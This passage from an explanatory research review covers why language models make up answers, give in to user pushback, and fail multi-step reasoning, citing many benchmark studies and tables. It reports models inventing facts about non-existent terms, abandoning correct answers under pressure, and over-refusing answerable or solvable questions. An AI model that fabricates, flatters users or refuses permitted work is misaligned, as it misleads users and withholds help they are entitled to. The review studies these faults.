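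This is good evidence that grading on accuracy makes a useful safeguard look harmful. It does not show that developers have rejected safeguards for this reason, or that new leaderboards would change their models. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Some benchmarks now score abstention separately. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists AA-Omniscience and FACTS.

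### One explanation or several

Kalai and colleagues apply the same account to letter counting. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told to answer only if it knew, it answered "2" or "3" across ten trials. They class this as a "poor model" error because letter counts, unlike birthdays, follow a simple rule, but a model that receives the word as D, EEP, SEE and K represents it badly. In both cases the model cannot tell a valid answer from a false one, and grading rewards it for answering anyway. This view is attractive because a single change to grading would discourage confident errors of every kind, without anyone having to diagnose them first.

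But the incentive to answer does not explain why the answer is wrong, and a fix usually has to address the cause of the error. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted the D correctly by spelling out the word, without any change in grading. Spelling would not help with Varnholt's birthday, which cannot be worked out from her name. Kalai and colleagues distinguish several sources of error, including falsehoods in the training text, unfamiliar kinds of question and problems too hard to compute. They also note that models have often invented book and article references even though most publications are mentioned many times, so facts seen only once cannot account for those errors.

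*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) also suggests that one remedy will not work in every case. The researchers steered 16 models, altering their internal activity to make them decline unanswerable questions. At the best setting for each model, made-up answers fell by an average of 13 percentage points in mathematics and 9 in code, but only 0.4 on factual questions, where just four models improved. Another technique might work better on facts, so the results are stronger evidence against a common remedy than against a common cause.

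*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive account. It argues that the architecture of language models gives them no way to detect missing information. In its experiments, an external "Oracle" controlled when a model could answer, and no false answers got through. But a perfect filter would block false answers whatever their cause, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic also found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline questions about unfamiliar names, which counts against the claim that models can't detect missing information.

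The two kinds of explanation are compatible. Grading may help explain why a model answers at all, while a missing fact, a hidden letter or a failed recall explains why that answer is wrong.

### Questions about things that do not exist

To study guessing on its own, researchers need questions where failed recall is impossible. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, built 62,411 names for things that do not exist by recombining parts of real ones, as in "levamisole dermatitis" or "Battle for Wagner". They discarded any name that occurred in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any answer that provides information about the named thing must then be made up. (A later web search suggested that 4.6% of a sample might exist after all, but removing those did not change the findings.)

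The table shows how often four of the 23 models failed to abstain on a subset of invented technical terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 51% | 6% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |

All four models did much better when asked directly whether the thing existed than when asked what it meant. The second question implies that the thing exists, and the models often accepted this. Someone investigating a doubtful answer can therefore start by asking the model whether the subject exists, although even Gemini 3.6 Flash got that wrong 6% of the time. The larger Llama model made up meanings about twice as often as the smaller one, so greater size did not prevent the problem.

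A low rate of made-up answers can also reflect general caution. The models that abstained most on invented names tended to abstain more on common real ones too. Abstaining replies can also contain false information, which Jung and Gonen found in 11 of the 64 they read. Qwen 3 8B, for instance, correctly questioned whether a "Delta Air train crash" had happened, then described a 2017 train derailment that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane.

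Although invented names are artificial, the models responded to them much as they did to rare real names. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare names and 0.31 with abstention on common ones.

The same behaviour can appear when programmers ask for something impossible. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 programming requests that no code could satisfy. The models wrote code with no basis in reality 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they had plenty of room to be more cautious.

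### Retrieval

Retrieval is the most direct remedy for a missing fact because it puts the fact in the prompt. It can also show that there is nothing to find. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial assistants with web search often abstained on invented names, probably because the search returned nothing. A rare real name is a harder case because a search may return a few pages that do not answer the question.

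When a search fails, the model can still either guess or abstain, and accuracy grading still rewards a guess. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, shows how differently retrieval systems can respond when the answer is missing. One system refused all ten unanswerable questions, but also 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones. Another never clearly refused, but usually acknowledged that the reports lacked the answer and then supplied related information. Whether that system looks careful or reckless depends on whether the grader counts such a reply as an abstention. Ten unanswerable questions are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the first system refused enough answerable questions for the errors to matter.

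An earlier answer in the conversation can also make retrieval less effective. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models neutral evidence, with or without a confident earlier reply from the assistant. The earlier reply lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points and gpt-oss's by 6.7. Someone who adds a document to correct a bad answer should therefore ask again in a new conversation.

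Retrieval does not fix errors that occur when the model already has all the information it needs. A web page about Varnholt will not help a model that subtracts wrongly, and searching is a roundabout way to count the letters in a word. Retrieval is still the most promising of these remedies for confabulations, but its effect is limited. When Kim and colleagues re-scored published methods, those that used outside knowledge corrected about a fifth of confabulations.

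### Fine-tuning on new facts

A developer can instead teach the model the missing facts through further training, called fine-tuning, but this can make guessing worse. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information could lower the hallucination rate at first, but the rate later rose. The new examples may have taught the model to answer without having the facts.

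PhantomBench provides newer evidence on models specialised in a subject. The table shows how often, on average, these models made up answers about non-existent terms in that subject.

| Subject | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90% | MedGemma 4B: 47% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 67% | BioMistral 7B: 76% |
| Law | Mistral 7B: 64% | SaulLM 7B: 90% |

Two of the three specialised models made up answers more often than the general model. This shows that a model trained on medical or legal text may be no better at recognising a medical or legal term that does not exist. The developers used different data and methods, so these comparisons cannot identify which part of the training caused the difference.

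Fine-tuning also helps only with the facts in the new material. If the model had failed to recall those facts, the developer has paid to teach it something it had already learned.

### Detecting disagreement between answers

A model that is guessing may give a different answer each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Semantic entropy uses this variation as a warning sign. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the entropy is $H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. For example, if five of ten answers give Varnholt's birth year as 1878, three as 1881 and two as 1890, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten give 1878, the entropy is zero, even if each is worded differently.

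Grouping answers by meaning matters because a model can be unsure what to say or only unsure how to say it, as co-author Sebastian Farquhar explains in Communications of the ACM's *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*. Farquhar also stresses that the method does not work when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. Many of DeepSeek V4 Flash's wrong answers on Wu and Xiao's invented vocabulary were like this. They never changed between attempts, so their entropy would have been zero.

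Disagreement between answers is also weak evidence of its cause. A model may vary its answers because it lacks the fact or because it recalls the fact only some of the time. If the system abstains in both cases, it loses answers that a better question could have recovered. The two-answer safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested, which works on the same principle, lowered the four models' accuracy by between 3 and 13 points. A detector is more useful when its warning triggers something other than abstention, such as a reworded question followed by a search.

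### Cautionary prompts

The easiest remedy is to state in the prompt that the model may decline to answer. This adds no knowledge, so it helps only if the model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested this with questions about people's preferences. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they should also prefer A to C. If nothing connects A to D, the right answer is that the preference between them cannot be determined. Four leading models often filled such gaps with assumptions. When asked to compare two sets of items, they almost always chose the set with the top-ranked item, even when that was its only item and the other set had 20.

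Giving the models a "not enough information" option helped on some tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro got better at recognizing when a comparison could not be determined from the information given, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to choose the option even when the comparison could be determined. The same thing happened when models had to match people or objects under certain rules and some of the problems had no solution. Telling the models to return nothing in such cases helped them detect unsolvable problems, but it also led them to declare solvable problems unsolvable.

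Those are reasoning tasks, but the pattern also appears when a model only has to find an answer in a text. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) added an example of an unanswerable question to the prompts of 13 models, which caused 272 new abstentions on answerable questions. The models' earlier answers to those questions had an average overlap score of 0.70 with the reference answers, compared with 0.75 for the questions they still answered, a difference that chance could explain. The example made the models more cautious but no better at choosing when to abstain. *Dr. No* (2026) reports a similar broad shift towards caution in models that answer questions about images.

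*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used factual questions to test the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. The 12 main models were versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the rule stated at a threshold of 0.75, they abstained 20% of the time. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

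The model that started at 91% abstention had little room to abstain more, but the rate also barely changed in other models that started between 38% and 66%. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, so stronger models may follow such a rule better. To judge whether a new prompt works, an investigator needs to know both how much it raised abstention and how many right answers it removed.

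### Training models to abstain

Training, unlike a prompt, could in principle teach a model which questions to decline. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold, using examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.3, which was not in the training examples, the model should have answered more questions than at 0.5, but it answered 17%, compared with 31% at 0.5.

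A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt, the model answered 93% of the questions. A developer who tested only the original prompt would have thought the guessing was fixed. The same kind of training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure may be specific to one model or recipe.

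Moon also tried leaving the decision to a separate program. The model gave its best answer, then judged in a new conversation whether that answer was correct. The program used questions with known answers to convert this judgement into a probability, and withheld the answer if the probability was below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it released 46% of answers, and 71% of those were right. At 0.75 it released 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 0.9 it released 4%, of which 89% were right. The method depends on having suitable questions to set up the program. When Moon set it up on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which includes more obscure subjects, it did worse at 0.75 than never answering.

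These methods don't give the user the missing fact, and they can all suppress facts the model could have recalled. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a factual test in which Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it answered, but refused 56.77% of the questions it should have answered.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, and can be worked out with the scoring rule. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of finance questions, tested a detector that flags questions the model cannot answer from the material provided. Answering only the unflagged questions raised accuracy from 57.55% to 85.92%, but the model then answered just 23.7% of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, right answers fell from about 58 to 20 and wrong ones from 42 to 3. The detector therefore lowers the score if wrong answers carry no penalty,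 and raises it only when the penalty exceeds about 0.95 points. At a penalty of 3, the model would score about −70 per 100 questions without the detector and +10 with it.

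## Giving in to the user or being unsure

Suppose a model correctly gives Ilse Varnholt's birth year as 1887, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model apologises and changes its answer to 1878. It may have deferred to the user, or it may have been unsure from the start, in which case repeating the original question could have produced the same change. If the first answer had been wrong, "Are you sure?" might have led the model to recheck it and correct itself. A developer who counts every changed answer as sycophancy may train the model to defend its mistakes.

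Researchers usually test for sycophancy by asking a model a question, pushing back on its answer and counting how often the answer changes. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, cite an experiment in which models changed an average of 46% of their answers, across ten models and seven tasks, when asked only "are you sure?" *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes using the word "sycophancy" only when the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the answer gets worse. Counting changed answers does not test the last condition, so the 46% figure does not show how many of the changes were sycophantic.

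### How sure the model was beforehand

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how sure seven models were before anyone pushed back. Each model answered multiple-choice questions on medicine, economics and business 100 times each at a temperature of 1, except GPT-5.4, which answered 50 times. A model's uncertainty on each question is the entropy of its answers, calculated like semantic entropy but over the listed options and with base-2 logarithms. It is zero when every run gives the same answer and 2 bits when the answers are spread evenly over four options.

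The researchers then suggested another wrong option and asked the model to choose between it and its original answer. Most models switched more often when they had been uncertain. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched 7.0% of the time when its entropy was zero and 77.2% when it was higher. Olmo 3.1 was an exception on business questions, where it switched about 5% of the time either way.

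Guo and colleagues call a switch at zero entropy, where the model had been fully certain, "pure sycophancy" and argue that the usual test overstates it. In their example, Mistral 3.2 switched its answer on 19.8% of all economics questions but on only 13.5% of those where it had been fully certain. These percentages have different denominators, so the second is not a part of the first. They also report a rate of 40.9% for the uncertain questions, which implies that Mistral was certain on about 77 of every 100 questions. It switched on about 10 of those and about 9 of the other 23, so roughly half of its switches came on questions where it had been certain.

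Some of the 9 switches on uncertain questions may also have been deference. If Mistral had deferred on these questions at the same 13.5% rate, it would have switched on about 3 of them, and uncertainty would explain the other 6 or so. Leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the seven models' average switch rate by only two to three points on each set of questions. A model is much more likely to switch from an answer it is unsure of, but uncertainty does not explain most of the switching in this study.

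Zero entropy also doesn't prove that a model knows the answer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that models had got wrong, sampled 15 more answers to each, and looked for cases where all 15 repeated the original mistake. Larger Qwen and Llama models made fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but these repeated errors were about as common or slightly more common. Semantic entropy did about as well as chance, or worse, at distinguishing repeated errors from right answers.

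A model that drops a consistent but wrong answer is giving up a mistake, not knowledge. Guo and colleagues counted switches whether or not the first answer was right, and the option they suggested was always wrong, so their test could not show a model correcting itself. To study deference alone, an investigator should first find the questions that the model answers both consistently and correctly, then push back only on those answers.

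A second model can help find mistakes that the first one repeats. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error. A second model helps less when both models lack the same information, as with the missing definitions that Wu and Xiao studied.

### What the pushback says

A user's objection can supply an answer as well as pressure. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, compares objections made before the model answers with objections made afterwards. On mathematics questions, it reported a sycophancy rate of 61.75% for early objections and 56.52% for late ones, and attributed the gap to timing. Gupta and colleagues audited the prompts and found that they also differed in content. At the two mildest of SycEval's four levels of pressure, the early objection named an answer, while the late one said only that the model was wrong.

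They added the missing condition, a late objection that also names an answer. The table shows how many percentage points naming an answer and the timing of the objection each changed the share of replies that matched the user's answer. A minus sign in the last column means the model followed the user less often when the objection came first.

| Model and question format | Naming an answer | Objecting first, with an answer named both times |
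|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

In three of the five comparisons, timing had the opposite effect from what SycEval reported. The audit can't show how much of SycEval's published gap came from naming, because SycEval tested commercial models and pooled all four levels of pressure.

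A user who names an answer gives the model information that is sometimes right. On multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-4B had answered correctly, naming a wrong answer did not make it give in more often (the rate went from 2.0% to 1.0%). On questions it had got wrong, naming the right answer raised the share it corrected from 13.8% to 42.4%. A single rate for "following the user" would count these added corrections as sycophancy.

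A claim of expertise can also make a model more likely to change its answer. When Guo and colleagues attributed the suggested answer to a panel of senior economists, Mistral 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 switched more often, even where they had been certain. The claim affected GPT-5.4 mainly where the model had been uncertain.

The other problem Gupta and colleagues found was an instruction to answer concisely, which SycEval adds to the pushback to make grading easier. When they moved it to the original question, the share of correct free-text answers that Llama 3.1 8B abandoned fell from 54.7% to 42.8%, while Qwen3-4B's overall rate hardly changed. Moving a formatting instruction could therefore be enough to change which model looks more sycophantic.

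### Room to reconsider

Instructions to be brief may matter because they leave the model no room to check its answer. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested this by changing how long the reply could be. Four open models with up to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions, and after every answer Lee told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The table shows the results for general-knowledge questions from MMLU and science questions from ARC-Challenge.

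| Model and questions | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 tokens | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 points |
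| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 points |

The extra room mostly increased self-correction. It did not make the models much better at keeping right answers, and Qwen3-4B abandoned more of them on MMLU. The corrections were also not just random switching. With four options, a model that always switched at random would correct a third of its wrong answers but abandon every right one.

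Whether pushback raises accuracy depends partly on the model's initial accuracy, $a$. If the model corrects a share $c$ of its wrong answers and abandons a share $k$ of its right ones, accuracy changes by $(1-a)c - ak$. Pushback therefore helps only when $a$ is below the break-even point, $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, the break-even point was $0.432/(0.432 + 0.136)$, or 76%, and initial accuracy was 66%, so pushback raised accuracy. For OLMo 2 7B on ARC, the break-even point was 74.2% and initial accuracy was 76.6%, so accuracy fell slightly, although chance could explain a drop of that size.

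The rule is harder for a strong model to satisfy. A model that is right 95% of the time improves overall only if it corrects its wrong answers at more than 19 times the rate at which it abandons right ones, so routinely asking it whether it is sure may well make its answers worse.

Lee's results also contain evidence of deference. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given at least a 90% probability. But an apology is poor evidence of deference. OLMo 2 7B began about 80% of its long replies on MMLU by conceding to the user, yet it abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. A grader that looks for phrases such as "You're right" would badly overestimate how often the model gave in.

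### How far an opinion should move an answer

A user's opinion can be evidence, so some movement towards it may be reasonable. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compared models' belief changes with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability a person should hold after seeing new evidence. They asked each model for the probability of an outcome $X$, and for the probability of seeing some evidence $E$ if $X$ were true and if it were false. From those estimates, the probability after seeing the evidence should be

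$$P(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \text{not } X)\,(1 - P(X))}.$$

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 50% chance of ending in a deal. It also estimates that a friendly remark is 60% likely if a deal is coming and 30% likely if not. After such a remark, it should put the chance of a deal at 67%. If its answer is 80% once the user predicts a deal, that is higher than its own estimates support.

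Atwell and colleagues also attributed the opinion to someone other than the user. This control separates the effect of any opinion from the extra effect of the opinion being the user's. GPT-4o-mini shifted by 0.398 on a log-odds scale when the user gave the opinion and by 0.323 when another person did. Llama 3.2 3B shifted by more than 0.5 when the user gave the opinion, but the other person's opinion had almost no effect. Both models would count as sycophantic under the usual test, although most of GPT-4o-mini's shift had little to do with the user.

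Giving in to the user sometimes brought a model closer to the Bayesian answer. When models had updated too much on the evidence, the user's opinion usually added to their error. When they had updated too little, it usually reduced the error, though for no good reason. This method needs no answer key, which makes it useful for moral and cultural questions. But it tests only whether a model's stated probabilities are consistent, not whether they are accurate. The Bayesian answer also leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that rightly gives weight to a knowledgeable user will appear wrong.

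Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a similar pattern in four stronger models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. They added a false claim to questions that the models could answer and varied its source. The models accepted the claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they accepted it far more often when it came from an apparently reliable expert, reference work or lookup tool. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided more often with the source.

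The researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. The user's false claim still had about the same effect, which is evidence against the idea that models agree to win approval in the conversation itself. Preference training may still have caused the habit, if rewards for agreement taught models to give users' claims too much weight regardless of who reads the answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is an excessive form of the useful practice of revising an answer in light of new information.

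### Agreement, praise and useful updating

People also use "sycophancy" for flattery, which appears to be a separate fault. In several models, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, identified patterns of internal activity for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. They then strengthened or weakened each pattern. Strengthening the praise pattern made the models flatter users more but hardly affected whether they agreed with false claims, and strengthening the pattern for agreeing with false claims had little effect on praise. So a developer who has made a model less flattering cannot assume that it will now resist a user's mistakes.

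Shapira and colleagues reached a compatible result by zeroing 1,000 weights that supported factual sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models then deferred less to false claims, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism produced undue praise for users' work or undue support for their moral views.

Removing those weights did make the models less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, although their scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The researchers then selected 1,000 weights again, using only examples in which a model followed a reliable source. About a third of these were also in the original set. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours rely on some of the same weights but not all.

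This need not conflict with the results of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who could change agreement with false claims while barely affecting agreement with true ones. They used simple sums and facts that the models already knew, so agreeing with a true claim did not require a model to change its mind. Shapira and colleagues also tested questions that the models had got wrong, where accepting the truth meant giving up an answer. A method could pass the easier test and still make a model reject corrections.

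### How resistance to pushback blocks corrections

A developer who sees a model abandon right answers may train it to keep them under pressure. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested what else this training changes. They pushed back on right answers by suggesting a wrong one without support, and responded to wrong answers with a note giving evidence for the right one. They then trained four small open models on examples of resisting pressure, accepting evidence, or both. The table shows how two of these methods changed Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour, in percentage points.

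| Training examples | Questions | Gave in to pressure | Accepted evidence | Accepted it as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | Fact-checking | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| Resisting pressure | Mathematics | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| Resisting pressure | Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| Both kinds | Fact-checking | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| Both kinds | Mathematics | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |
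| Both kinds | Obscure facts | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |

On fact-checking questions, training against pressure made the model give in less often but reduced its acceptance of good evidence by even more. A developer who measured only how often the model gave in would have judged the training a success. The same kind of training improved both behaviours on obscure facts, so the damage was not inevitable. Adding examples of accepting evidence prevented the loss on fact-checking questions, but on mathematics the model then gave in to pressure more often than before. For Qwen3-8B, which already rarely gave in, training on both kinds of example failed to improve both behaviours on three of the four question sets.

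*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also reports signs of overcorrection. In one test, the user tentatively suggested the right answer to 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly. Three older 7-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned on examples of disagreeing with users, accepted between 27.4% and 46.7% of these corrections. Models prompted to think step by step accepted 60.9% to 75.2%, but they showed little resistance to false suggestions. The researchers' own method, which rewards reasoning steps that bring the model closer to the right answer, did well on both tests.

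The comparison omits the original models without any special prompt, so it cannot show how much the fine-tuning lowered acceptance. Rejecting an unsupported suggestion is not always a fault, because a model with no relevant knowledge cannot distinguish a user's true guess from a false one. The results of Ma and colleagues are better evidence of harm because their models rejected notes that supported the correction.

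Steering a model away from agreement can also make it agree less with true statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama 3 8B this way and tested it with opposite claims on each topic. On topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better, its agreement fell by 89%. But it also agreed 14% less with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. A test that used only the false statements would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed with those even before steering.

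When Qwen3-4B replied without reasoning, Lee's steering stopped it from abandoning any right answers but also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change. Steering only when the model's first answer was right would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but steering based on Lee's best method of predicting whether that answer was right raised it by only 0.4 points.

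Prompts are easier to try, but they can reduce one fault while worsening another. Shapira and colleagues found that instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to follow reliable sources. Across prompts and frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tested similar instructions on Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao, using 12,165 yes-or-no questions that allowed "uncertain" as an answer. When the user held a false belief, the instructions raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points but did not improve DeepSeek's or Doubao's. In some settings they reduced agreement with the false belief but turned more correct answers into "uncertain".

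Even without such fixes, a model may score low on sycophancy because it is stubborn. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from an apparently reliable source, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 adopted it 98% of the time. In half of these cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right.

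### Testing with true and false claims

A better test must include users who are sometimes right. The table shows how an investigator could build such a test from questions like the one about Varnholt, who was born in 1887.

| First answer | What the user adds | Desired response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | "I think it was 1878." | Keep 1887 | Deference, or uncertainty about the first answer |
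| 1878 | "I think it was 1887." | Recheck, and change if the model can confirm it | Stubbornness, or a missing fact |
| 1878 | A birth record giving 1887 | Change to 1887 | Overcorrection, if the model previously accepted such records |
| 1887 | A record for another Varnholt, born in 1878 | Keep 1887 | Acceptance of any document, relevant or not |

The last row is included because the notes in the test by Ma and colleagues always supported the right answer, so a model that copied whatever a note contained would have done well. The true and false claims should also use the same wording and both name an answer, so that they differ only in whether they are true.

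The investigator should first ask each question many times, without adding a claim or pushing back, to see how stable the first answer is. Because some answers will change by chance, the investigator should also ask the model to answer again without expressing doubt about its first answer. The model needs enough room in its replies to check its work, and each version of the test needs several runs. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that gives in on 20% of runs may never do so when it always takes the most probable token.

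The results should show separately how often the model abandoned a right answer, corrected a wrong one, or switched to "I don't know". If a model gives in mainly where its first answers were unstable, supplying the missing fact is a better fix than training it to be firm. If it drops stable, correct answers for unsupported claims, training may help, but the examples should include good corrections from users as well as bad ones. Repeating the whole test on new questions after training would show whether the model has learned to tell good corrections from bad ones or only to stop changing its answers.

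## Reasoning errors and the effect of longer reasoning

A model that knows when Ilse Varnholt died, and at what age, can still get her birth year wrong by subtracting badly. This is a reasoning error, a wrong conclusion drawn from facts the model had. The wrong year looks the same as a confabulated one, and people often respond to either by letting the model reason for longer. Longer reasoning may fix the subtraction, but it cannot supply a date the model never learned.

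### Asking for each fact separately

To test whether a model had the facts but misused them, an investigator asks for each fact in its own conversation and then asks the full question in another. If the separate answers are right and the full answer is wrong, a missing fact is probably not the cause. The conversations have to be separate because earlier answers left in the prompt would help the model answer the full question.

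In 2022, Press and colleagues used an early form of this test to describe what they called the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it as the share of cases in which a model gets from $x$ to $f(x)$ and from $f(x)$ to $g(f(x))$, but not directly from $x$ to $g(f(x))$. For example, $f$ might map a play to the country where it is set, and $g$ might map a country to its capital.

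*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) applied the test to 20 such chains and three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model correctly answered at least 19 of the 20 questions about each step, but only 11 to 14 of the combined questions. In many of the errors, the model gave the answer to the first step. For example, when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country, a model would answer "Denmark". Asking for the country first and then its capital should fix an error like that.

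Other work suggests why models don't use the facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of model internals in which a model retrieved the linking item, such as Denmark, but its later layers often didn't use it. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) attributes such failures to the data a model was pretrained on. Its models could name a person's friend and give that friend's birthday in separate questions, but for one group of people they failed when a single question asked for the friend's birthday.

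*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models failed up to 18% of two-step questions despite answering both parts correctly. They also sometimes got the full question right but a part wrong. A correct final answer is therefore poor evidence that the model reached it by reasoning through the steps.

A useful follow-up is to put the facts in the prompt and ask the full question again. If the error persists, that suggests the model cannot combine the facts. If the error disappears, the model probably had trouble recalling the facts while answering a harder question.

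### Scientists who fit the same description

In July 2026, Hu, Tong and colleagues released TrapQA, a benchmark built around the separate-facts test, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They collected profiles of 9,090 scientists from Wikipedia and paired scientists who had very similar careers. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that broadly fitted both people, followed by a clue that ruled one of them out.

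One description is of a theoretical physicist and mathematician who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten because Einstein won the prize. In separate conversations, the model is also asked whether each man won the prize.

Four models, each run at two settings, answered all 2,925 such questions without web search. The table shows how often they chose wrongly when given only the two names and when given both full profiles. The last two columns cover only cases where the model answered both separate questions correctly.

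| Model and setting | Wrong, names only | Wrong, with profiles | Wrong when both facts were right | Share of all errors with both facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 0.2% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 3.4% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
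| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.2% | 0% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 0% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 0% | 6.3% | 53.0% |

With low thinking, Claude made 699 errors, and in 424 of them it had correctly answered the separate questions about both facts. More training text about these scientists would be unlikely to fix those 424. Knowing the facts did help, though, since Claude chose wrongly on 19.0% of the questions where it had both facts right and on 39.7% of the others.

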